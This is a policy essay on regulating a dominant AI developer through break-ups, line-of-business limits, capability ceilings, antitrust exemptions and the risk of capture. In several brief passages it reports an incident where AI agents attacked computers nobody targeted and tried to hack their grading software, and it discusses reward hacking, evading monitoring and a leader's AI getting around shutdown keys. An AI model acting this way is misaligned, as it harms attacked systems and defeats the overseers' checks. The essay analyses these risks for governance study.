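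Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but research spending in the industry rose too. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that oil-related patents rose by 15 per cent after the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport to exclude competing refiners. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that a break-up can increase innovation when one company controls a bottleneck that others need. However, two cases are a small sample, and the bottleneck was physical in both.

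### How Bell's restrictions ended

Greene began lifting the restrictions in 1987. He let the regional companies enter unrelated businesses and transmit information that others had produced, but kept the bans on long-distance service, manufacturing and producing information. Around 99 per cent of traffic to customers still passed through their lines, so they had the same power over competitors that Bell once had.

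An appeals court then told Greene to lift the ban on information services unless he could conclude that the regional companies' entry into the market was certain to lessen competition. The Justice Department, which had once called the ban essential, now wanted to end it, but its only new evidence was a summary of current regulations. In July 1991 Greene reluctantly lifted the ban, although he had found that the companies still had market power. Congress replaced the rest of the decree in 1996 with a law that let the regional companies offer long-distance service once regulators approved. By the end of 2006, one of the seven regional companies had bought three of the others and AT&T, and taken AT&T's name.

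The main separation had lasted twelve years, far longer than a three-month lead in AI, but a decisive advantage would last longer still. The Justice Department's reversal also shows that a separation depends on enforcers still wanting it years later, and a rich AI leader would have plenty of time to change their minds.

### Four places to cut an AI company

The AI industry offers at least four possible cuts. The table shows the main benefit and cost of each.

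| Cut | What it would prevent | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from cloud computing | Cloud companies keeping their best chips for themselves | Chips and data centres designed for each other |
| Cloud computing from models | Cloud companies favouring their own models | Investment in developers, and data centres planned around training |
| Models from applications | Developers cutting off or slowing down competing applications | Models trained together with the products that use them |
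| Commercial from military work | A company using its hold over the armed forces to protect its other businesses | Quick military access to the newest models |

**Separating chips from cloud computing.** Several large cloud companies design their own AI chips, partly to depend less on Nvidia. Von Thun and Hanley (2024) object in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* that these chips do little to help other companies. If a cloud company's chip business were split off, it would have to look for outside customers, which might give smaller developers more choice. But it would lose its guaranteed buyer, and if it failed, Nvidia would be stronger than before. Splitting off the chip business would barely affect Nvidia, whose power comes from selling chips to almost everyone.

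Narechania and Sitaraman's main proposal is to separate **cloud computing from models**. Cloud companies would sell computing power to all developers as a commodity, like electricity. They could no longer profit from models or applications, so they would have to improve their computing service. Google, for example, would have to put its Gemini models and its cloud business in different companies.

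A strict version would also stop cloud companies from investing in developers. Von Thun and Hanley see these investments as a threat to competition, but they also think independent start-ups can hardly survive without them. Losing this money would matter more to a new developer with no revenue than to Anthropic or OpenAI, which now each take in tens of billions of dollars a year.

This split would reduce a capability lead less than one might expect. Larkfield, the hypothetical leader with 100,000 chips, could rent the same number from an independent cloud company if it outbid everyone else. But the cloud company would know how much computing power Larkfield was using, so a regulator would no longer have to rely on Larkfield for that information.

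One way to split up a leader is to separate its models from its applications. A developer with no applications would have had no competing product to protect when it decided whether to supply Windsurf. But a split would complicate training, because developers now improve their models partly by training them on the work their own products do, such as writing and testing code. The two companies could share the necessary data by contract, though probably with more delay and argument.

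Separation could also raise prices. Suppose Larkfield has the only good model and sells its coding assistant to 10 million people for $20 a month. Serving each customer costs it $10 a month, including $6 for the model, and each $1 increase in price would lose it a million customers. Its most profitable price is therefore $20. If a regulator splits Larkfield into a model company and an application company, and both are monopolies, each adds its own margin. The model company charges $16, the application company charges $25, and half the customers leave. If many application companies compete instead, they can't add much margin, and the price stays at about $20. Customers then gain only if somebody builds a better or cheaper application than Larkfield's, because the model is still a monopoly.

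A government could separate an AI leader's commercial business from its military work. In the 1950s, the Defense Department sided with Bell against the Justice Department because of Bell's defence research. If a separate contractor had done that research, the Defense Department would have had less reason to protect a telephone monopoly. An AI leader with military customers could count on similar support, or threaten to withdraw its help if the government regulated its commercial business.

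A military spin-off would remove that threat, but the two defence ministries would still rely on Larkfield's drone software, whoever owned it. The new company would also need better models as the technology improved. If it trained them itself, the government would pay for much of the same work twice. If it bought them from the commercial company, the ministries would still depend on that company indirectly.

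### Why an AI developer is harder to divide

Bell's local network had clear boundaries. The 1982 decree defined local service by geographic area, and telecommunications as carrying a user's information "without change in the form or content". It defined an information service as "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information". An AI model can do most of these things in a single answer.

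This makes it hard to keep a developer out of named markets. If a law bars Larkfield from selling legal software, its customers can still ask its general-purpose assistant to draft their contracts. A regulator could order the assistant to refuse legal work, but customers would lose a useful service, and somebody would have to decide whether explaining a lease counts as legal work. The boundary between models and applications is also hard to draw, because a chatbot is a model with a fairly thin layer of software around it, and each new model may do something that used to need a separate application.

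A line-of-business restriction is more practical when a business needs things that officials can see. Larkfield could start giving legal advice overnight, but it could not build a billion drones in secret. A law could therefore bar AI developers from owning weapons factories, mines or large robot manufacturers, which are some of the main assets a leader might use to turn a temporary lead into lasting power. Larkfield might get around the ban by designing the drones and paying another company to make them, so the law would have to cover exclusive contracts as well as ownership.

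Dividing the assets raises a different problem because two companies can have identical copies of a model, unlike the telephone lines divided in the Bell break-up. If a regulator separates Larkfield's application business from its model business and gives both a copy of the model, the application company can immediately compete as a model developer, at least until its copy goes out of date. If only one company gets the model, the other becomes its customer.

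Copying the model is more useful if the aim is to create two complete developers. Each half could start with the same model and 50,000 chips. Each would then have five times as many chips as a rival with 10,000, down from Larkfield's ten times, and neither could force extortionate terms on customers while the other offered an equally good model. However, thieves would have two places to steal the model from, and the halves would have a strong reason to race each other.

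Staff knowledge is harder to divide. The Bell decree made AT&T transfer enough people and rights to technical information for the local companies to run on their own, and required its laboratories to support them until September 1987. Those companies mostly needed to keep an existing network running, but two AI developers created by a breakup would each have to invent the next training method, which may depend on a few dozen researchers. A court could assign those researchers to different companies but could not make them stay. If most of the best ones chose the same company, it would regain much of the old lead.

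If AI did most of a leader's research, a regulator might have a better chance of splitting the leader evenly, provided it still obeyed the order. Both halves could run copies of the same automated researchers, so the number of chips in each half would matter more than who worked there. Chips are much easier to count and divide than expertise.

### Would a foreign rival take the lead?

An AI leader facing a break-up would probably argue, as AT&T did in the 1950s, that national security requires keeping it whole. Governments should be suspicious of this claim when the company itself makes it, but it could be true.

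By a rough calculation, splitting a leader in two could set each half back about four months if each had half the training budget. This assumes that training budgets grow threefold a year and that better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, which together multiply effective computing power by about 8.5 a year. The best Chinese open-weight model lags by three months, so the split could be enough to put a Chinese developer ahead of both halves. The delay could be longer if each half also had too few researchers, or shorter if investors quickly replaced the missing money.

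At present, splitting the leading American developer would not necessarily put China ahead of the United States, because several other American developers are close to the frontier and would keep their full budgets. The danger is greater if one company is far ahead of its domestic competitors but only a few months ahead of a foreign one. In that case the company would have the most power at home, but its government would also have the most to lose by splitting it. If the leader were a year ahead of everyone, each half would still be about eight months ahead of the foreign rival.

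Separating cloud computing from models carries less of this risk, since a developer could keep its whole training budget. But Bell took two years to reorganise after agreeing to its break-up, and a foreign rival would keep advancing while an AI company did the same. The Bell break-up also made it easier for foreign companies to sell in the United States. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that foreign inventors obtained more American patents afterwards, though some of these probably covered technology that companies such as Ericsson, NTT and Nokia had already developed at home. Telephone customers benefited from having more foreign suppliers, but a government that feared a foreign decisive advantage would see the same result as a drawback.

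## Could the law limit a leader's internal use of AI or the size of its lead?

An AI leader might gain more from using its best system than from selling it, and this is the most serious flaw in comparing it to a utility. A power company could hardly use its expensive machinery if it stopped selling electricity. Price limits, access duties and separation all govern a company's dealings with customers and competitors, so they would do little to constrain a company that kept its system to itself.

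Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical leader, has a model that predicts share prices slightly better than other traders can. If it invests $50 billion of its own money and beats the market by 10 percentage points, it makes an extra $5 billion a year without overcharging customers or refusing to supply rivals. A line-of-business restriction could stop this, and regulators could check compliance because brokers and exchanges keep records of trades. Larkfield could also use the model to break into other companies' computers. That is already a crime, so the difficulty would be detecting it. Research is the hardest use to restrict, because it could widen the lead fastest and a law can hardly ban an AI developer from using AI in its own work.

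Internal systems often have fewer restrictions than public ones, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, change experimental software and start training runs. When a company sells a model, users, journalists and competitors soon notice some of its faults, and officials can learn from them. Officials don't get this information about a model that never leaves the company.

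### What do frontier AI laws require?

Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What regulators receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Probably, if the company uses the system in the EU | A high-level description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential risk summaries every three months, and incident reports within 15 days |
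| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers whose models have a link to New York | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a registration every two years |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025 | Partly | Code, training data and parameters, if officials ask for them |

Both state laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to release a frontier model or use it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines extensive use. California counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Larkfield is a closed laboratory with investors but no customers, so it would probably not have to send the summaries, however powerful its model was.

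The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company that uses AI to develop its next commercial model should not qualify. A model that staff use only in California would probably fall outside the Act. Developers must give regulators detailed reports, including test results, only when they place a model on the market. One of the Act's recitals treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, so regulators could argue that they should get these reports for internal models too. But Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive only a general description.

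Even a clear rule can fall behind the system it covers. A company might assess its model in January and retrain it a little every day until March. It also decides which changes are large enough to report, so it may judge each one too small. At the pace implied by Cotra's estimate, capability would rise by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 between quarterly summaries.

Regulators also depend on the developer for nearly everything they know. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's parameters, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the company, so it would not affect a developer that never planned a release. New York's register lists developers but not the systems they run internally. The summaries the two states receive omit the underlying test data, and neither law provides for an independent check.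 California protects some employees who report dangers, and their reports may be the most likely way for officials to learn about a secret system.

Even if companies complied fully with these rules, officials would only learn about a lead. None of the rules limits how much research a model may do. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue takes in every eight minutes.

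Regulators of other dangerous industries see much more. Kwon and Casper cite American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before testing begins. The nearest equivalent in AI is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and it has since begun working with some. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

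### A permit for more capability

Utility law does have a tool that limits growth directly. From 1920, an American railway needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission before it could build a new line, and many states still require a similar certificate for a power plant. Officials ask whether the public needs the new capacity, mainly so that customers don't pay for wasteful duplication. Under an AI version, a developer would need a certificate before training a more capable model, and officials would ask whether the developer could control it.

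Such permits can also protect established companies. From 1935, trucking firms needed certificates, and existing carriers could oppose a newcomer's application. For an AI permit, it would also be hard to define new capacity. An official can see a half-built power station, but a developer can produce a more capable model by using better methods on the chips it already has.

Amodei's September essay is the best-known proposal for slowing the growth of capability. He gave two reasons for it. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. There had also been an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over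 the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

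On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without human control.

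Amodei wants time for safety work, and argues that a coordinated slowdown would provide it without developers giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead. Whether a slowdown would also shrink a lead depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a follower is three months behind Larkfield and both improve at the same speed. If a speed limit halves the pace of both companies, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower needs six months to cover it. If a ceiling on capability holds Larkfield at its present level, the follower catches up in three months. A ceiling is therefore the better tool against a decisive advantage, provided that Larkfield obeys it and somebody can measure capability.

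### What is perplexity?

OpenAI proposed a ceiling of this kind in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers agree on common limits based on *perplexity* (how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they reached a specified milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

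On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using Pachocki's yardstick. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that they also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage. Their essay named no outside body to check that developers kept to the limits.

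A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had a probability *p*, the model's *loss* on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and 0.69 if it gave the correct token a probability of one half. For a text of *N* tokens, developers take the average:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

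perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. After *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, developers measure perplexity on text the model did not see in training.

OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, which seems small for such a large change in ability. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

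The loss has also started to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI almost three years at the old rate, but would take less than five months at the new one. Part of the acceleration could be measurement error, because the test set is small.

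Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits because it also falls when a developer finds better pretraining methods. According to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a cap on computing power would miss much of the recent acceleration, which seems to come from such methods.

### Why perplexity can mislead

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

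Loss does not measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan compared OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal capability score. The figures below come from The Rupture Brief, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), and the Chinese news site Ifeng's *OpenAI Proposes a "Speed Limit Sign" for AI, Anthropic Responds* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
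|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A ceiling set just below 0.904 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar losses, though almost three years separate them. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could have kept improving its products for most of that time without breaking the agreement.

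In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a ceiling would slow progress now. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If this holds for closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a ceiling could at most halve the speed of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had almost doubled, so halving it would roughly restore the old pace, which would be a useful delay but would not stop progress.

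Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z can still be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A less obvious cheat would be to give those tokens a very low probability instead. If 1 per cent of the tokens in the test contain a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million, each has a loss of 13.8. This raises the average loss from 0.68 to about 0.81, which hides most of a year's progress at the current rate.

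Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training methods and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They think auditors would probably notice flagrant cheating, but some cases would be hard to judge. For example, a developer might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, but this could also change the model's score.

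Developers also can't compare their scores directly, because each tests on its own code and has its own *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same page. If one tokenizer splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Developers could fix this fairly easily by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test.

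Kaplan's last objection is that a ceiling on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to get them in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The worst problem with limiting the size of a lead may be what Larsen and colleagues call *overhang*. Researchers could keep finding better methods that a perplexity ceiling stopped them from using. If better methods halve the computing power needed every four months, a company could store up an eightfold improvement during a one-year freeze. Larkfield would appear level with its competitors but could pull far ahead as soon as it broke the agreement or the limit expired. Limiting how many chips a developer may use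 for research has a similar weakness, since the developer could move chips back to research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity ceiling because it would gain time and set a standard that others could improve, but they would prefer to restrict the search for better pretraining methods as well.

Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the closest to what a regulator would need to know about a leader's internal use, but it is very hard to turn into a legal limit, since even METR's estimate for Anthropic varied widely with the method.

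### Would it be legal to slow down together?

A company that slows down alone breaks no competition law, but it may lose its position to a less careful rival. If several companies agree to slow down, they may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, such as those among competitors to fix prices. They judge others by weighing the benefits and harms, and they could treat an agreement to improve products more slowly either way.

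A safety purpose might not be enough to save such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe construction. The Supreme Court held that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. In Europe, Article 101 of the EU's main treaty explicitly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. It should matter that AI companies say they want to hold back a technology that could harm the public, while the carmakers held back one that would have protected it. Article 101 also allows agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but the companies would have to prove those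 benefits.

A lawsuit is already testing the American rule. Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in California on 18 September, less than a week after Amodei published his essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which they say could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want an injunction and triple damages.

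Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint's evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The complaint presents the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

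The case is weaker than the sequence of events suggests. Executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to carry it out, and the companies might have spent those weeks sharing safety research. The plaintiffs also have to show that the slowdown harmed them, which may be difficult because OpenAI released a new flagship model in November. But even a weak case can discourage companies from talking to one another, because losing could mean paying triple damages.

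Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and protection from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

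Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. He also doubts that the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse". They propose instead a structure for safety talks that would serve until Washington provides real leadership.

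The companies have a better case than these critics suggest. Each might prefer a slower race but be unwilling to risk slowing down alone, and an agreement can solve that problem. Pachocki published figures that help OpenAI's competitors, and a ceiling would stop the leader first while followers caught up, so neither looks like an attempt to shut out competitors. That suspicion is more reasonable for a speed limit, which would preserve the companies' current ranking, or for audits that only large companies could afford. A broad antitrust exemption would also be dangerous, because companies that meet to discuss safety could discuss prices and release dates too.

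Companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate about whether existing law can already tell genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion. It largely can for joint research, because a 1984 law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research projects and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies have notified the government. An agreement not to train a better model goes well beyond joint research, so it probably needs explicit permission. Congress could limit that permission to a published ceiling that outsiders verify, and exclude any discussion of prices, customers or release dates.

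A ceiling set by statute would avoid most of this dispute, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its competitors. Companies may lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that joint lobbying does not violate the Sherman Act, even if the companies hope to hurt their competitors. A statute would also bind the leader, which is the company least likely to join a voluntary agreement and the one whose participation matters most. Amodei's November proposals call for legislation.

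## What if the leader outgrows its regulator?

A law that limits a leader's capability works only if the government can make the leader obey. Utility regulators have always assumed that the state is stronger than the company and can learn enough about it to give sensible orders. This was usually true of power companies. A power company might hire better lawyers than the commission that set its prices, but it could not move its power stations abroad or defy a court for long.

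An AI leader might outgrow its regulator in three ways, all of which are older than AI. It could hide too much from the regulator, gain influence over the officials who are supposed to control it, or become so useful to the government that nobody dares to punish it.

### Hidden costs and effort

A regulator can see what a company spends, but not how much it needed to spend. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1986) described the problem with a simple equation:

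C = β − e

C is the cost the regulator sees, β is what the service would cost without extra effort from managers, and *e* is what managers save by working harder. Only the company knows β and *e*, so a high C could mean that the service is expensive to provide or that managers made little effort.

Suppose β is either $20 billion or $26 billion a year for Larkfield. Hard work would save $4 billion in either case, but the managers would want $2 billion in return. If the regulator reimburses whatever Larkfield spends, nobody works harder, and customers pay $20 billion or $26 billion. If the regulator sets a fixed sum instead, it has to allow $24 billion, or a high-cost Larkfield would stop providing the service. A low-cost Larkfield would then spend $18 billion, including the managers' reward, and keep the other $6 billion.

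Laffont and Tirole's solution is for the regulator to offer a choice of contracts. A low-cost company chooses a fixed sum and works hard. A high-cost company chooses a contract that reimburses part of its spending, and works less hard. This is better than a single contract, but the regulator still has to leave the low-cost company some profit so that it doesn't pretend to have high costs.

With a fixed sum, the company's extra profit equals the gap between the two possible costs. Regulators of power companies can narrow this gap by comparing similar companies, but a sole AI leader would have no similar company. The earlier estimates of a developer's fixed costs ranged from $4 billion to $20 billion. If a regulator knew no more than that, Larkfield could keep up to $16 billion a year, and nobody could prove it was overpaid.

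Officials who care more about a company's power than its prices would need to know what its internal models can do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR, assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, partly in a secure environment on its premises. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, conversations with staff, and publication. The pilot is much better than relying on the company's own summaries, but it is voluntary and run by the company being assessed.

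### Capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, and that officials run it mainly for the industries' benefit. Economists call this *regulatory capture*. It happens because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people with a little at stake each. A rule worth $5 billion a year to Larkfield might cost 250 million customers $20 each. Larkfield would pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but few customers would spend an afternoon fighting it.

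Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and stricter where railways depended on short journeys, which trucks could easily take over.

The railways' regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, is the most famous example of capture, but historians disagree about it. Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that the railways had wanted federal regulation because their agreements to hold prices up kept collapsing. His best-known evidence is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became attorney general the next year. Olney advised a railway president not to seek the Commission's abolition, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Albro Martin replied in 1971 that the Commission had later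 refused the railways the price increases they needed, which left them short of investment. A 1989 study by Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast found that the original law benefited both railways and customers who sent goods short distances, at the expense of those who sent them long distances.

The Commission therefore did not always serve the railways. Its history suggests that capture depends on which other groups are organised enough to resist it. AI companies currently challenge each other, as Kaplan did when he criticised OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity. A company with a decisive lead would have no equally rich competitor with a reason to expose its weak arguments.

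### When the government needs the company

The Defense Department helped AT&T keep its equipment business in 1956 because it needed Bell Labs. The US government still relies on private companies for most of its advanced weapons, but it has a lot of control over those companies. According to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), this is because the government is the main buyer, decides who gets security clearances, places its own staff in contractors' factories, and can require companies to fill its orders first. The contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials, and spreading their factories across politically important districts.

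AI companies depend much less on government orders. The military awards mentioned earlier were capped at $200 million per developer. Even if the government spent all of that in one year, it would be about 0.3 per cent of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was taking in by August 2026. The government could hardly control such a company by threatening to stop buying from it.

The government could easily come to depend on the company instead. When the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, other developers could still offer good models. If Larkfield had the only model good enough to defend military networks, the same order would hurt the government more than the company. Larkfield might not even have to make a threat, since officials would know what they stood to lose.

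### What is already happening?

The table separates what has happened in the United States from what people fear.

| Problem | Observed by December 2026 | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence out of the public report | A company hides a large lead from officials who are looking for it |
| Capture | AI companies and investors finance political campaigns, and officials have discussed taking shares in the companies | One company uses AI to win most of its legal and political disputes |
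| Dependence | The armed forces buy AI from several private developers | One developer supplies something the state can't replace, and uses this to avoid regulation |

So far, the state is stronger than the AI companies. A private letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic disable its two best models in June, and the administration refused the antitrust exemption the companies wanted.

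Advanced AI could change this balance by making legal and political work very cheap. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities already choose when to ask for new prices. A company with excellent forecasts could also predict how each commissioner and judge would react, and tailor every application to match. It could also flood a regulator with documents, which has already been done without advanced AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for broadband providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that a campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced 8.5 million of those.

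Regulators could use AI too, and an official might use a good model to review a million pages overnight. This would help a lot if the regulator and the leader had the same model. But the leader might keep its best model for itself, and the regulator would probably have to rent a model from a company it regulates.

Fast AI progress would make all of this worse. Bostrom compares it to a military campaign, which commanders in the field have to direct because nobody can run it through regulations. He suggests holding regular meetings between the company and senior officials, or placing government representatives inside the company. This would give officials better information, but people who work with a company every day may come to adopt its views.

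### Rules made before anyone leads

Another approach is to agree on limits before anyone knows whom they will bind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this a veil of ignorance, and argues that most people would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it.

Suppose five AI developers have equal chances of becoming the sole leader, a position worth $10 trillion. They could agree that each will get $2 trillion whoever wins. If the value their owners place on money rises with the square root of the amount, a certain $2 trillion is as good as a 45 per cent chance of $10 trillion. All five should therefore sign now, but a developer that comes to believe its chance is above 45 per cent will refuse, and overconfident founders might refuse from the start.

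A leader that agreed to rules early would have the least reason to keep its word after gaining a decisive advantage. Early rules are therefore safer if they change who controls the chips and data centres than if they rely on the leader to obey later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties.

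Bostrom describes a technical version in which several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and data centres would run only while enough of them sent regular approval. If five countries held keys and the data centres needed three approvals, it would take three countries to shut them down. Bostrom wants this to protect investors from a government that tries to seize the company. It could also protect the public from the company, if the company's AI couldn't find a way around it.

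Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that one central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to join would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Companies that choose their own overseers may seek lax certification, and Ball includes safeguards against this. But the legal protection would do little for a leader that keeps its best model away from customers. Larkfield, as a closed laboratory, would therefore have almost no reason to join.

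### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

A company can also bind itself in advance. The best-known attempt is in OpenAI's charter, published in 2018. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the promise as one of the ways the company had structured itself to encourage a good outcome.

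The charter containing the promise was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, but the promise seems to have lost much of its importance. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles no longer included it, and OpenAI's June *OpenAI public policy agenda* (2026) says that five newer principles guide the company's work.

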